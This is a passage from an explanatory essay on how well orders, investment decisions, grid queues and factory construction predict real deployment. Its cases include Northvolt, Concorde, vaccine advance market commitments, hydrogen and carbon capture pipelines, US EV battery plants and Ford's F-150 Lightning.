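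Amazon's order for Rivian vans has a better record, though deliveries have been slow. Amazon hoped to have 10,000 vans on the road as early as 2022 but had just over 1,000 that November. By the end of 2024, it had more than 20,000. Meeting the 2030 date would take about 13,000 deliveries a year, compared with about 8,000 a year since large-scale deliveries began in mid-2022. Amazon was also a major shareholder in Rivian, and it wanted the vans for its own parcels, so it didn't have to predict what another company's customers would want.

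Lordstown Motors, an Ohio start-up, claimed pre-orders for an electric business pickup while it was raising money to build the truck. In February 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had exaggerated demand. Lordstown had said the pre-orders came from commercial fleets, but many came from companies that had no fleet or did not intend to use the truck themselves. The company's own investigation in 2021 had found that one customer with a large number of pre-orders did not appear to have the money to buy the trucks. Long before the regulator's finding, a forecaster could have asked who the customers were and how many vehicles they ran.

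### Northvolt

An order becomes a delivery only if the buyer still wants the goods and the supplier can make them. Northvolt, a Swedish battery company, had willing buyers but could not make what they ordered. It reported more than $50 billion in orders from customers including BMW, Volkswagen, Volvo Cars and the truck maker Scania. These were established manufacturers that needed batteries, and some had invested in the company.

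Northvolt's main factory, in Skellefteå in northern Sweden, had a planned first-phase capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year. In 2023, it produced less than 1% of that. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024 after delays and continued to buy cells from other suppliers. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States that November and for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

The orders were therefore good evidence that carmakers would use many batteries, but poor evidence that Northvolt would make them. Carmakers know how many cars they expect to build, but they could not know whether a new company would learn to produce cells reliably by the million. Even Volkswagen, which was Northvolt's largest shareholder and presumably saw more than most, lost its investment. The factory's monthly output would have been a forecaster's most useful check on the order book.

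### Concorde

Airlines had done something similar half a century earlier with Concorde, a supersonic airliner that British and French manufacturers were developing together. By 1967, 16 airlines held options on 74 of the aircraft. Only two ever placed firm orders and took delivery, and both belonged to the governments that had paid for the aircraft. In 1972, BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, ordered five and Air France ordered four. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options in January 1973, and most of the other airlines followed. The two state airlines eventually put 14 Concordes into service, some of which they acquired for token sums because the manufacturers could not sell them elsewhere.

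The airlines had also been hedging. By the end of the 1960s, 26 airlines had reserved delivery positions for 122 supersonic aircraft from Boeing. Congress stopped funding the project in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. No airline wanted to be the only one without a supersonic jet if the jets succeeded, so even an airline with serious doubts had reason to pay a modest fee for an early place in the queue. The two lists totalled almost 200 aircraft, but they came from much the same airlines, all waiting to see the same things, including running costs and whether governments would allow sonic booms over land.

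### A commitment that worked

Buyers can also promise to pay for a product before it is available in quantity. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to get vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children, to poor countries. This was the first advance market commitment, in which donors commit to topping up the price of a product that meets a set standard. The pledges were legally binding and backed by the World Bank, so manufacturers did not have to rely on the donors' goodwill.

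Manufacturers had to commit as well. A company that undertook to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, against a target of 200 million doses a year, had a claim on 15% of the fund:

30 ÷ 200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million

The company received $7 a dose, including $3.50 from the fund, until its share of the fund ran out after about 64 million doses. It could charge at most $3.50 a dose for the rest of its 300 million doses. The higher early price helped to pay for the factory, and a company that delivered no doses received no money from the fund.

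*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that manufacturers developed three pneumococcal vaccines under an advance market commitment, and that more than 150 million children have received them. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This is one comparison between two different vaccines, so other causes may account for part of the gap.

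Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the subsidy went to large companies for products they had mostly developed already. That may be a fair criticism of the price, but the products' late stage of development also helps explain why the commitment was such a good predictor. Pfizer and GSK, the first two suppliers, had vaccines close to approval, so the remaining obstacle was building enough factory capacity to supply customers who could not pay much. Money could remove that obstacle, as it had for Shenzhen's buses. The same pledge for a vaccine that nobody knew how to make would have been much weaker evidence that children would soon receive it.

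### Orders in established industries

Most orders in the economy are for ordinary machines from experienced suppliers, and they are far more reliable. Each month, the US Census Bureau surveys manufacturers about their shipments and unfilled orders and works out new orders from the answers:

new orders = shipments + (unfilled orders now − unfilled orders a month earlier)

Economists focus most on core capital goods, which are machinery, computers and other business equipment, excluding aircraft and military goods. Over several years, total shipments of these goods differ from total new orders only by the change in the backlog, which is small compared with output over that period. Measured this way, the completion rate is close to 100%.

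That figure is partly a product of the formula. When a customer cancels an order, the backlog shrinks and the formula subtracts the cancelled amount from that month's new orders, so the series cannot show what share of orders customers cancel. The Bureau also asks companies to count only orders backed by binding documents, although companies in some industries apply the rule loosely. Cybertruck reservations and most "up to" agreements would not have qualified.

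The series is better evidence about timing. In the recession of 2008 and 2009, new orders for core capital goods fell by more than a quarter from their 2008 peak. Shipments fell later and by less, roughly a fifth, because manufacturers were still working through their backlogs. Zarnowitz (1973), in *Orders, Production, and Investment*, described the same pattern in industries that make goods to order, where orders turn earlier than shipments and swing more widely. The Conference Board, a business research group, therefore includes core capital goods orders in its index of leading indicators. Orders usually give only a few months' warning, and a single month's figure is too noisy to mean much.

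Orders for machine tools predict shipments because the buyer has usually used a similar machine and the supplier has made hundreds of them. The main uncertainty is whether the buyer's own business will stay strong, which the buyer can judge well. By contrast, Waymo in 2018 did not know when its cars would be able to drive without staff, and Northvolt's customers did not know whether its factory would work. A forecaster can therefore use capital goods orders to estimate next quarter's shipments of forklifts, but should not apply the completion rate of those orders to the first large order for a new kind of machine. Orders for AI chips fall in between, because experienced manufacturers make the chips for uses that are still partly untested.

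## From investment decision to operation: hydrogen, carbon capture and power plants

Large orders for new machines are too few to support reliable statistics, and the best-known ones are famous because they went wrong. There are far more energy projects, and agencies and grid operators list thousands of planned plants, often years before construction starts. Researchers can go back to an old list and check what became of each entry. These checks provide the best available evidence on how often planned plants start operating, how late and at what size.

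### Stages before the investment decision

A planned energy plant usually goes through two stages before its owners take a final investment decision (FID). At the concept stage, a developer has announced a rough size, a place and a start date. At the feasibility stage, engineers estimate what the plant would cost and whether it would be profitable.

The labels for a project's early stages are less informative than they seem. Odenweller and Ueckerdt point out that the International Energy Agency (IEA) has no stated standard of credibility for listing a hydrogen project as a concept, and that some projects in its "feasibility study" category may not have started a study. A final investment decision (FID) should be much more informative. Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, describe it as the point at which the developer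 and its investors are satisfied that they have reduced every serious risk, from engineering to politics, or have a plan for dealing with it. They add that optimism and misaligned incentives often weaken this discipline in practice.

### Hydrogen plants due in 2023

Odenweller and Ueckerdt compared the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions of the IEA's hydrogen database and tracked 190 projects that developers had scheduled for 2023. Because the database contains errors, they checked 524 entries by hand, which accounted for at least 90% of the capacity due in 2022 and 2023. They also determined which of the 2023 plants were running. If a plant ran below its advertised capacity, as the world's largest plant in Kuqa, China, did, they counted only the working part.

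By 2021, developers had promised to open 4.3 gigawatts (GW) in 2023. That total fell to 2.6 GW in the 2022 edition and 1 GW in the October 2023 edition. Only 0.3 GW opened, so even the list published less than three months before the end of the year was about three times too high.

No project that lacked a final investment decision (FID) in the 2021 or 2022 edition opened on time in 2023. Of the capacity that had passed its FID or was under construction in the 2022 edition, 8% opened on time, compared with 3% of all the capacity in that edition. This increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 2 or 3, because around 40% of the listed capacity had reached this stage and nearly all of it was late. The absence of an FID was much stronger evidence, since it practically ruled out opening on time.

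This is a strict test, because a plant due in December 2023 that opened in January 2024 counts as late. Odenweller and Ueckerdt also did not search for plants missing from the database, so the true on-time rate may be somewhat higher.

Ueckerdt has since published another figure in *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a page from the Austrian university IT:U. Developers delivered 0.5 GW on time, 4% of the 12.5 GW they had announced a year earlier. That 12.5 GW matches the total the earlier study found scheduled for 2024, of which nearly 5 GW had a final investment decision or was under construction. Even if all the capacity delivered on time came from that group, it would be only about a tenth of the group's total.

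Hydrogen capacity has nevertheless grown by more than 50% a year over the past five years, according to IT:U. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) reports that it doubled in 2025 and passed 4 GW, with nearly three-quarters of the new capacity in China. The 2021 edition implied a world total of 7.1 GW by the end of 2023, but the real total was 0.9 GW, and two years later it was still not much more than half the promised amount. Developers had at least another 2.5 GW under construction for 2026, which would bring the total close to 7 GW if no projects were delayed. The total promised for 2023 will therefore arrive about three years late at best.

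As developers' promises for the near term collapsed, their promises for distant years grew. Between the 2021 and 2023 editions, the capacity promised for 2030 rose from 161 GW to 422 GW, and 97% of it had no final investment decision. Promises for 2030 have since shrunk too. The IEA measures them in tonnes of hydrogen and includes hydrogen made from fossil fuels with carbon capture. Projects announced by 2024 could have produced 49 million tonnes a year by 2030, according to the IEA's *The hydrogen sector continues to grow despite persistent barriers and project cancellations* (2025). That figure fell to 37 million tonnes in 2025 and 27 million in 2026.

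Projects with an FID have held up better against the 2030 date than against the 2023 one. The IEA's *Only a small fraction of the total project pipeline can realistically start* (2025) sorted projects by stage, size, location and intended use. It rated about 4 million tonnes a year as almost certain by 2030, because the plants were already running, under construction or past their FID, and another 6 million tonnes as having "strong potential". A year later, the almost certain amount had grown slightly to 4.3 million tonnes, while the amount with strong potential had shrunk to about 2 million. This is only one year's evidence, but it suggests that an FID is a much better guide to whether a hydrogen plant will open than to when.

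### Carbon capture and the 2030 forecast

Most of the late hydrogen plants could still open. Carbon capture has a longer history, so researchers can count how many of its plants never opened. These plants separate carbon dioxide from natural gas or from the exhaust of power stations and factories, so that operators can store it underground.

Kazlou and colleagues listed every project they could find since 1972 that would capture at least 100,000 tonnes a year. They combined old databases and industry reports with a search for projects in each country. Where records lacked a project's start or end date, they looked for its first and last mentions online. Projects that developers dropped before anyone wrote about them are probably missing, so the 88% failure rate may be too low.

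If every carbon capture plan made before 2018 had succeeded, the world could now capture about 0.27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rather than about 0.04 billion. Power stations dominated those early plans, and more than 90% of their planned capacity failed. Newer plans include more factories and other sites, which have had lower failure rates. Kazlou and colleagues applied each plant type's past failure rate to the newer plans and got an overall failure rate of 76%.

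They also chose early American nuclear power as an optimistic comparison. Owners abandoned 45% of the nuclear capacity planned between 1972 and 1982. Nuclear plants were large, complex, expensive and dependent on government policy, as carbon capture projects are. But nuclear power already supplied 3% of American electricity at the start of that period, and the oil crises gave governments a strong reason to support it. Carbon capture has neither advantage, so a 45% failure rate would be a very good result for it.

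The forecast for 2030 follows from a simple formula:

capacity in 2030 = capacity now + planned additions × (1 − failure rate)

Developers' plans in 2022 would have added about 0.30 billion tonnes a year by 2030. A typical project takes five years, so most projects announced after 2025 will open too late to count. Kazlou and colleagues therefore also considered the case in which developers doubled their plans by 2025. With rounded inputs, the formula gives their results to within 0.01 billion tonnes:

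| Plans | Failure rate | Calculation | Capacity in 2030 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2022 | 88%, all past carbon capture | 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.12 | 0.07 |
| As in 2022 | 76%, adjusted for type of plant | 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.24 | 0.11 |
| As in 2022 | 45%, early American nuclear | 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Doubled by 2025 | 45%, early American nuclear | 0.04 + 0.60 × 0.55 | 0.37 |

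If fully carried out, the 2022 plans would have delivered 0.34 billion tonnes, slightly more than the median of 0.3 billion in scenarios that limit warming to 2°C. If projects fail at the historical rate, the total would be less than a quarter of that median.

The highest forecast is about five times the lowest. Most of the proportional difference comes from a lower failure rate, and the rest comes from the doubling of plans. The method applies the same overall rate to a plant under construction and to one that has only been announced. A forecaster in late 2026 could be more precise by using a separate rate for each stage. The hydrogen record suggests that this would narrow the range considerably, since projects that still have no final investment decision are unlikely to open by 2030.

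### Customers who have already signed

In *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage*, Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2021) studied 39 American projects, all those with enough documentation, to find what distinguished the successes from the failures. More than 80% of proposed carbon capture projects had failed, but that rate alone doesn't show which projects will fail.

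The researchers scored each project on 12 attributes, according to the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering. Three concern money: the cost, the credibility of the project's finances and the credibility of government incentives. Three describe the plant: its technological readiness, its location and the burden of removing the carbon dioxide. The other six concern its surroundings: regulatory difficulty, industry opposition, public opposition, the number of people nearby, the effect on jobs and the state's willingness to accept fossil-fuel infrastructure.

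They then built two statistical models of which projects succeeded and a third from expert judgements. The credibility of revenues and incentives was among the most important attributes in all three, along with capital cost and technological readiness. Most of the successful projects had secured unconditional incentives at the start and arranged in advance to sell their carbon dioxide to oil companies, which pump it into ageing fields to push out more oil.

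With 39 projects and 12 attributes, the statistical models have only about three projects per attribute and can't reliably separate the attributes' effects. The experts' assessments are a partial check, but the experts knew the industry's history and may have been describing the same famous cases. Cause may also run the other way, because a project that looks likely to succeed will find customers more easily. This matters less to a forecaster than to a government, since a signed customer can help predict success without causing it.

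The hydrogen industry has few such customers. The IEA found that agreements to buy plants' future output covered about 1.7 million tonnes a year in 2025, but only around a fifth of that volume had binding terms. Since 2020, preliminary agreements covering 0.8 million tonnes a year have fallen through.

The IEA reports that binding hydrogen supply contracts signed by refineries led to final investment decisions in Europe and India. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, sought 500,000 tonnes a year for its refineries and had signed contracts for 200,000 by the end of 2025. European refiners have a reason to pay extra because EU rules set targets for renewable fuels in transport. Steelmakers can't absorb the higher price as easily. They have signed contracts for less than 2% of the hydrogen they sought, and one suspended the largest hydrogen tender by a steelmaker in 2024 because the bids were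 too high.

A tender is much weaker evidence than a signed contract, and even a signed contract may depend on uncertain subsidies. In mid-2025, an Indian state agency chose suppliers of renewable ammonia, which is made from green hydrogen, for 13 fertiliser plants. The buyers were due to sign by the end of the year. By March 2026, 11 companies had signed for more than 90% of the volume and two had withdrawn. The IEA still doubts that all the deals will go ahead, because some suppliers set low prices in the hope of regional subsidies that may never arrive.

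### Power plants in the queue for the grid

Hydrogen and carbon capture are still young industries, but most plants in the American queue for grid connections use proven technology. The queue therefore shows how many plans fail even when the technology works. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory sorted 19,510 applications from 2000 to 2019 by technology and recorded their status at the end of 2024.

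| Technology | Capacity completed | Capacity withdrawn | Applications completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 30% | 61% | 45% |
| Nuclear | 21% | 74% | 58% |
| Gas | 17% | 82% | 30% |
| Wind | 15% | 79% | 20% |
| Solar | 9% | 72% | 13% |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 51% | 9% |
| Geothermal | 6% | 91% | 14% |
| Batteries | 5% | 63% | 8% |

Solar seems to have a much lower completion rate than gas, but many solar applications are recent and still undecided. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the solar capacity, so its final completion rate could be from 9% to 28%. Nearly all the gas applications have been resolved, so gas will end up at 17% or 18%. For nuclear power, the completion rate by capacity is very different from the rate by number of applications. Many of the small applications were probably for extra output from existing reactors, which is much easier to deliver than a new plant.

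The American Public Power Association reports that the overall completion rate is still 13% of capacity in the laboratory's latest edition, which adds applications from 2020 and tracks all applications to the end of 2025.

Signing a connection agreement considerably improves a plant's chances of being completed. Of the capacity covered by agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 42% was operating by the end of 2024 and 43% had been withdrawn. The rest was undecided, so the final completion rate will be between 42% and 57%. Measured by number of agreements, it will be between 49% and 64%. These figures are weighted towards the central states and Texas, which supplied more than half of the agreements with known dates.

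Connection agreements became a worse guide to timing. The median time from agreement to completion rose from 11 months for plants completed in 2007 to 35 months for those completed in 2024. In California, the typical solar plant built since 2018 took more than four years to complete after signing, mostly because of power contracts, permits and unfinished transmission lines.

Developers' proposed opening dates are almost useless for predicting total capacity additions. At the end of 2024, plants in the queue that were due to open before 2028 totaled 1,400 GW. If those dates had been accurate, the existing American fleet of about 1,320 GW would have more than doubled in three years.

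The 2023 reforms to grid connection rules are a rough test of whether making commitments more expensive deters doubtful developers. Federal regulators raised the deposits that developers can lose and now require them to control 90% of the site before applying. In 2024, the volume of new applications fell by nearly half, as expected. But California's grid operator accepted no new applications that year, and other regions had delayed theirs, so the deposits explain only part of the fall.

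### Factory-made parts and custom-built plants

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are modular, meaning that factories make identical units that crews can install by the thousand. Nuclear power stations and carbon capture plants are largely custom-built for their sites. Many researchers expect modular projects to keep to their plans better.

Greig and colleagues used a database of more than 1,100 clean-energy projects to compare the cost and schedule that owners approved at the final investment decision (FID) with the actual cost and schedule. The comparison covered 482 projects for cost and 401 for schedule. On average, projects cost 1.84 times as much as planned and took 1.51 times as long. Nuclear plants had the worst cost overruns, and without them the averages fall to 1.17 for cost and 1.39 for time. Hydrogen plants had the worst delays. Solar plants came closest to their budgets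 and schedules.

Delays of this kind explain part of hydrogen plants' poor on-time record. A project with a two-year schedule that takes 1.39 times as long opens about nine months late. If scheduled opening dates were spread evenly over the year, a delay of that length would make three plants in four miss their promised calendar year. Odenweller and Ueckerdt found that 92% of the capacity with an FID missed its promised year, so hydrogen plants do worse than ordinary energy projects, but by less than the 8% on-time figure suggests.

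Solar benefits from standard designs and from construction that resembles a production line, where crews get better by repeating the same task. It has also benefited from decades of falling panel prices. Owners usually paid less for panels than they had estimated at the final investment decision, which made up for overruns elsewhere. If panel prices stop falling, solar may lose some of its advantage. Greig and colleagues also cite a study of more than ten thousand renewable projects, which found that delays have grown worse this century for projects of every type and size.

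These results differ from those for the grid queue, where solar has one of the lowest completion rates, because the two measures start at different stages. Greig and colleagues included only projects that owners had financed and finished, so their data contain no cancellations. The queue includes every project for which someone filed an application, and solar farms are easy to propose. A developer can apply for five sites and build on the best one. Modularity therefore seems to make funded projects more predictable, but it also makes it easy to announce projects that never get funding. A forecaster can rely on a solar farm's scheduled opening date after the FID, but should not treat the size of the solar queue as a forecast of what will be built.

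Electrolysis plants, which make hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, are only partly modular. The stack, where the splitting happens, can come off a production line, but the rest of the plant needs custom engineering. Odenweller and Ueckerdt argue that this makes the whole project more prone to delays. In 2025, the IEA estimated that more than half of planned electrolysis capacity was behind its developers' schedules, compared with 20% of planned capacity for making hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture. It attributed the difference to experience, as large carbon capture plants had been running for years, whereas nobody had built electrolysis plants on that scale before.

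A carbon capture plant also needs a pipeline and a storage site, which other companies often build. Three large hydrogen plants with carbon capture in the Netherlands were due to open in 2026, but their owners have postponed them to the second half of 2027 because the shared carbon dioxide network is late. The owners' final investment decisions were poor evidence of when the plants would open, because the opening dates depended on another company's pipeline.

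### Pandemic, interest rates and policy

The hydrogen projects due in 2022 and 2023 faced unusual difficulties. The pandemic disrupted supplies, electricity prices in Europe soared and interest rates rose. If these events caused the failures, the failure rates from those years would be too pessimistic a guide to later projects.

There is little evidence that the pandemic was the main cause of the poor completion rate. Developers delivered 6% of the promised capacity on time in 2022, 7% in 2023 and 4% in the latest count, so the rate did not recover when supply chains did. Interest rates are harder to rule out because they were still high in 2024. But 88% of carbon capture projects failed in the decades before the pandemic, which included the 2010s, when interest rates were very low. Chinese companies also expanded hydrogen production quickly after the pandemic. The shocks probably made the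 completion rate worse, but it would have been poor without them.

Policy explains more, because green hydrogen cost more than seven times as much as natural gas in 2024, by Odenweller and Ueckerdt's estimate, and almost no one will buy it without a subsidy or a legal obligation. Developers announced projects expecting support that arrived late or with unclear rules. For such projects, secured revenue and settled policy are nearly the same thing, and a forecaster can check both by asking who has promised in writing to cover the price difference.

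American power plants show how quickly a change in policy can reduce a list of projects, even when the technology works as well as before. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026), from the company that collects the laboratory's data, reports that withdrawals from the queue peaked in the second half of 2025, partly because of that year's federal tax law and partly because many projects in the central states reached deadlines at the same time. Solar, wind and battery capacity in the queue all fell over the year, while gas capacity rose by 86%. S&P Global (2026) found that renewables' share of proposed generation had fallen in 39 states.

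Generous subsidies can also make an FID less informative if they expire on a fixed date. Greig and colleagues interviewed 20 senior executives about such subsidies and concluded that the deadlines may push developers to rush their studies, which leads to less accurate estimates and more delays and failures. A cluster of FIDs just before a subsidy expires therefore deserves less trust than the same number spread over several years.

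Analysts can sometimes compare a whole list of projects with the money available to support them. Odenweller and Ueckerdt calculated that completing all 422 GW of hydrogen capacity promised for 2030 would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies without carbon pricing. Governments had announced about $0.3 trillion by September 2023. That would have supported about 61 GW, and rules requiring industries to use green hydrogen might have supported a similar amount. Most of the promised capacity therefore had no visible source of income, regardless of whether developers could build it on time.

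## Factories for electric and driverless vehicles

A solar farm counts as deployed once it runs, but a running car factory is still a step away from deployment because its cars need buyers and, if they are driverless, working software and permission to use public roads. Even so, if expensive commitments are better evidence than cheap ones, a plant under construction should be the strongest advance sign of deployment, since it can cost billions of dollars. Vehicles are a hard test of that claim because demand changed sharply while companies were still building factories.

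### What a factory commits its owner to

A company that starts building a factory commits itself to less than the announced investment. It pays builders and equipment makers in stages, so it can stop halfway and lose little more than it has already spent. The building, power supply and trained workers would suit many products. Only the specialised tooling, such as the dies that press one model's body panels, is nearly worthless if the company drops the planned product. The company also has no obligation to run the plant at full capacity once it opens.

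News reports describe factories with four different figures, which can be far apart.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investment | What a firm says it will spend | The firm can delay, shrink or cancel the plan |
| Actual investment | Money spent on buildings and equipment in a given period | It reflects decisions made years earlier |
| Installed capacity | What the owner says the plant could make in a year | Many plants run well below it |
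| Output | What the plant makes | Some of it may go unsold |

American plants could make 2.58 million electric vehicles a year in early 2025, according to *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2025* (2025) by the research firm Rhodium Group. Americans bought about 1.6 million in 2024, which would have filled only 62% of that capacity even if American plants had made all of them. Stated capacity can also change faster than production. Hyundai raised the stated capacity of its Georgia plant from 300,000 vehicles a year to 500,000, but the number it makes will depend on the market. Production can also fall far short of plans. Northvolt's first battery factory made under 1% of its planned output in 2023.

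### American plants since 2022

In August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act gave American manufacturers a tax credit for each battery cell or solar panel they made and extended credits for electric car buyers. Spending on clean technology factories rose from $9 billion in 2021 to $50 billion in 2024, according to *Worlds Apart* (Larsen, Pitt and colleagues, 2026). Battery plants accounted for about three-quarters of the growth.

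These figures, in billions of dollars, come from the Clean Investment Monitor, a database that Rhodium Group runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It counts money as actual investment only when companies spend it, after a project has broken ground. The figures include solar and wind factories, but the electric vehicle supply chain has received about 80% to 90% of the money in recent quarters.

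| Quarter | Spent | Newly announced | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 12 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 |

The spending figures for the first three quarters of 2025 are approximate because they are calculated from percentage changes reported later. Spending fell for a sixth consecutive quarter in the first quarter of 2026, to $8 billion, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *US Clean Technology Manufacturing Investment in Q1 2026*. Two quarters later, it was at its lowest since early 2023. Clean Investment Monitor's *US Clean Technology Manufacturing in Q2 2026* attributes 77% of the jump in announcements in the second quarter of 2026 to solar factories, so the jump had little to do with cars.

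Newly announced commitments peaked at the end of 2022, seven quarters before spending peaked in the third quarter of 2024. Construction spending therefore lags companies' views of a market. Spending on electric vehicle assembly plants reached a record $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In the same quarter, consumers spent 42% less on electric vehicles than a year earlier, and no company announced a new assembly plant. A forecast of the next year's sales based on construction spending would have been most optimistic when consumer spending had already fallen.

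Companies cancelled $23 billion of factory projects in 2025, compared with $6 billion in the previous seven years combined, according to Rhodium Group's *US Q4 2025 Update*. The electric vehicle supply chain accounted for 97% of the 2025 total. Cancellations reached a quarterly record in the fourth quarter, when Ford dropped plans for electric vehicles at plants in Tennessee and Ohio, GM ended plans to make electric drive units in Toledo, and the battery maker Gotion dropped a planned $2.4 billion factory in Michigan.

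Cancelled projects still made up only 10% of all the investment announced since 2018, so most of the plants seemed to be going ahead. *The State of Clean Energy Manufacturing in Q4 2025* (Vining and Shok, 2026), from the research firm Atlas Public Policy, used a separate database and similarly found that about 80% of active announced investment was operating or under construction at the end of 2025.

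The word "active" excludes cancelled projects, so the 80% is not a completion rate. Companies had announced $272.5 billion in total and cancelled $33.2 billion of it. Counting the cancelled projects gives this division:

- operating or under construction: about 70%
- cancelled: about 12%
- still only planned: about 18%

This is a far better record than that of hydrogen plants or carbon capture, partly because many of the companies already made cars or batteries, and partly because the list goes back to 2000, so its older projects had plenty of time to open. Three-quarters of the active investment announced since mid-2021 was operating or under construction.

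The 80% also includes plants under construction, which may never open. Vining and Shok report that some of the cancelled projects were under construction and a few were already operating. The direct test would be to follow every plant that had broken ground by a given date, as Odenweller and Ueckerdt did with hydrogen projects. Without that test, we know that most announced factory money leads to construction, but not how often construction leads to a working plant.

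More cancellations followed. Between January 2025 and June 2026, companies cancelled 17% of announced investment in electric vehicles, 14% in batteries, 8% in solar and 2% in grid equipment, according to *The State of Clean Energy Manufacturing in Q2 2026* (Vining and Taylor, 2026). Some of these cancellations were relocations, because the database marks a plant as cancelled when its owner moves production elsewhere and records the new site separately. Companies can also scale back a plant without cancelling it. In April 2026, Rivian cut the planned capacity of its Georgia factory from 400,000 to 300,000 vehicles a year when it renegotiated a government loan.

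### What the policy changes did

In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal tax law, removed much of the support that companies had expected. It kept most of the credit for making batteries, but denied it to manufacturers that relied too heavily on suppliers from China and some other countries. The law also closed a loan programme that Ford, GM and Rivian had used to finance large plants. The $7,500 credit for buyers of electric cars ended in September.

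Buyers rushed to beat the deadline, and consumer spending on electric vehicles then fell 43% between the third and fourth quarters. Dealers' stocks of electric vehicles rose from 46 days' worth of sales in September to 168 in January 2026, compared with less than 100 for petrol and diesel cars. The government also relaxed federal emissions standards and revoked California's authority to set stricter ones, which 17 other states had followed.

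Rhodium Group had projected that electric cars would make up 56% to 69% of American passenger vehicle sales in 2032. After the changes, it projected 18% to 36%. In early 2025, it expected sales of at least 10 million electric vehicles a year in the early 2030s, more than the 6.84 million a year that the plants it counted could make by 2035 if companies finished them all. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so by a rough calculation, a share of 18% to 36% means sales of 3 million to 6 million, fewer than the same plants could make.

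Policy was not the only cause. Companies cancelled $7 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2025, before Congress had passed the law, though some may have expected it. That quarter, the battery maker Freyr gave up a $2.6 billion plant in Georgia, and Kore Power, another battery maker, gave up a plant in Arizona. Most of the other cancellations that year came while Congress was debating the law or after it passed, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of weak demand.

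Factories that were already close to completion mostly opened anyway. American capacity to make battery cells roughly doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026). That implies about 400 gigawatt-hours a year, about two and a half times what American cars and power grids used in 2024. Construction correctly predicted that the factories would be finished, but not whether American drivers would want that many batteries.

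### From car batteries to grid storage

Battery makers found other customers in electricity storage. Honda began producing batteries for data centres at an Ohio factory originally built to supply electric cars (Wang, *Honda, GM, and Ford redirect capacity to energy storage*, 2026). Ford decided to make storage systems at its battery sites in Kentucky and Michigan (Plant Services, *Ford ends F-150 EV production, shifts to energy storage and hybrids*, 2025). No American battery project announced in the first quarter of 2026 was solely for electric vehicles.

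*AI data centers give idle EV battery capacity a second life* (Huang, 2026) attributes the switch partly to slower growth in North American electric car sales and partly to the power needs of data centres. Chinese companies made a similar change. Nearly two-thirds of the battery investment they announced in 2025 was for storage or for plants that could serve both markets, up from about 15% in 2021.

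A battery plant is weaker evidence about electric cars if its owner can switch to selling to power companies when drivers lose interest. The owner then risks losing less than the full cost of the plant, so even a company with doubts about electric cars may be willing to build the plant. The same flexibility makes the plant better evidence that somebody will use batteries, since it will fail only if both markets do.

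Conversion has limits, because capacity to make one kind of battery cannot always replace capacity to make another. Most of Europe's planned battery factories are meant for nickel-based cells, while demand is moving towards cheaper iron-phosphate cells, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2026 Update on Global Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2026). A forecaster who adds up every planned plant in Europe will therefore overestimate their output of the cells buyers want.

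### Ford's electric pickup

In May 2021, Ford unveiled the F-150 Lightning, an electric version of America's best-selling truck, with a starting price of about $40,000. Customers could reserve one with a refundable $100 deposit. InsideEVs recorded 20,000 reservations in the first 12 hours, 100,000 in three weeks and almost 200,000 by November. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, expected more than 80% of the reservations to become sales, or about 160,000 trucks.

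Ford enlarged the plant to match. When production began in 2022, Ford cited the 200,000 reservations, planned to reach a rate of 150,000 trucks a year in 2023 and put its total investment at $950 million. It sold about 24,000 Lightnings in 2023. In 2024, the truck's best year, it sold about 33,500, which was 22% of the planned rate. By the end of 2024, Ford had sold about 73,000, less than half of what Farley's estimate implied.

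The price was one reason. Ford never sold the truck for close to the promised $40,000, and the 2025 model started at around $55,000, according to Michigan Public's *Ford pulls the plug on the F-150 Lightning electric pickup truck* (2025). Reservations made at the promised price were therefore poor evidence of demand at the actual price, as they had been for Tesla's Cybertruck.

In December 2025, Ford ended production of the electric F-150 Lightning and announced $19.5 billion in charges, which also covered other changes to its electric vehicle business. It had already moved the Lightning plant's hourly workers to petrol and hybrid trucks, according to Automotive Logistics' *Ford scraps F-150 Lightning in favour of 'next-generation' hybrid*. A fire at a supplier had left Ford short of aluminium, and the Lightning used more aluminium and earned less than other trucks. Ford will also use its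 new Tennessee plant, planned for the next generation of electric pickups, to build trucks without electric drive from 2029, according to Fortune (2025).

Ford enlarged the plant because of the reservations, so its $950 million investment mostly reflected the same $100 deposits and was not independent evidence of demand. Ford knew more than outsiders about its costs, so the investment should have been better evidence about the price than about the number of buyers, but Ford got the price wrong too. American electric vehicle sales could fill 62% of the industry's capacity. A forecaster who applied that share to the planned 150,000 trucks a year would still have expected sales of 93,000, almost three times those of the best year.

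### China's battery plants

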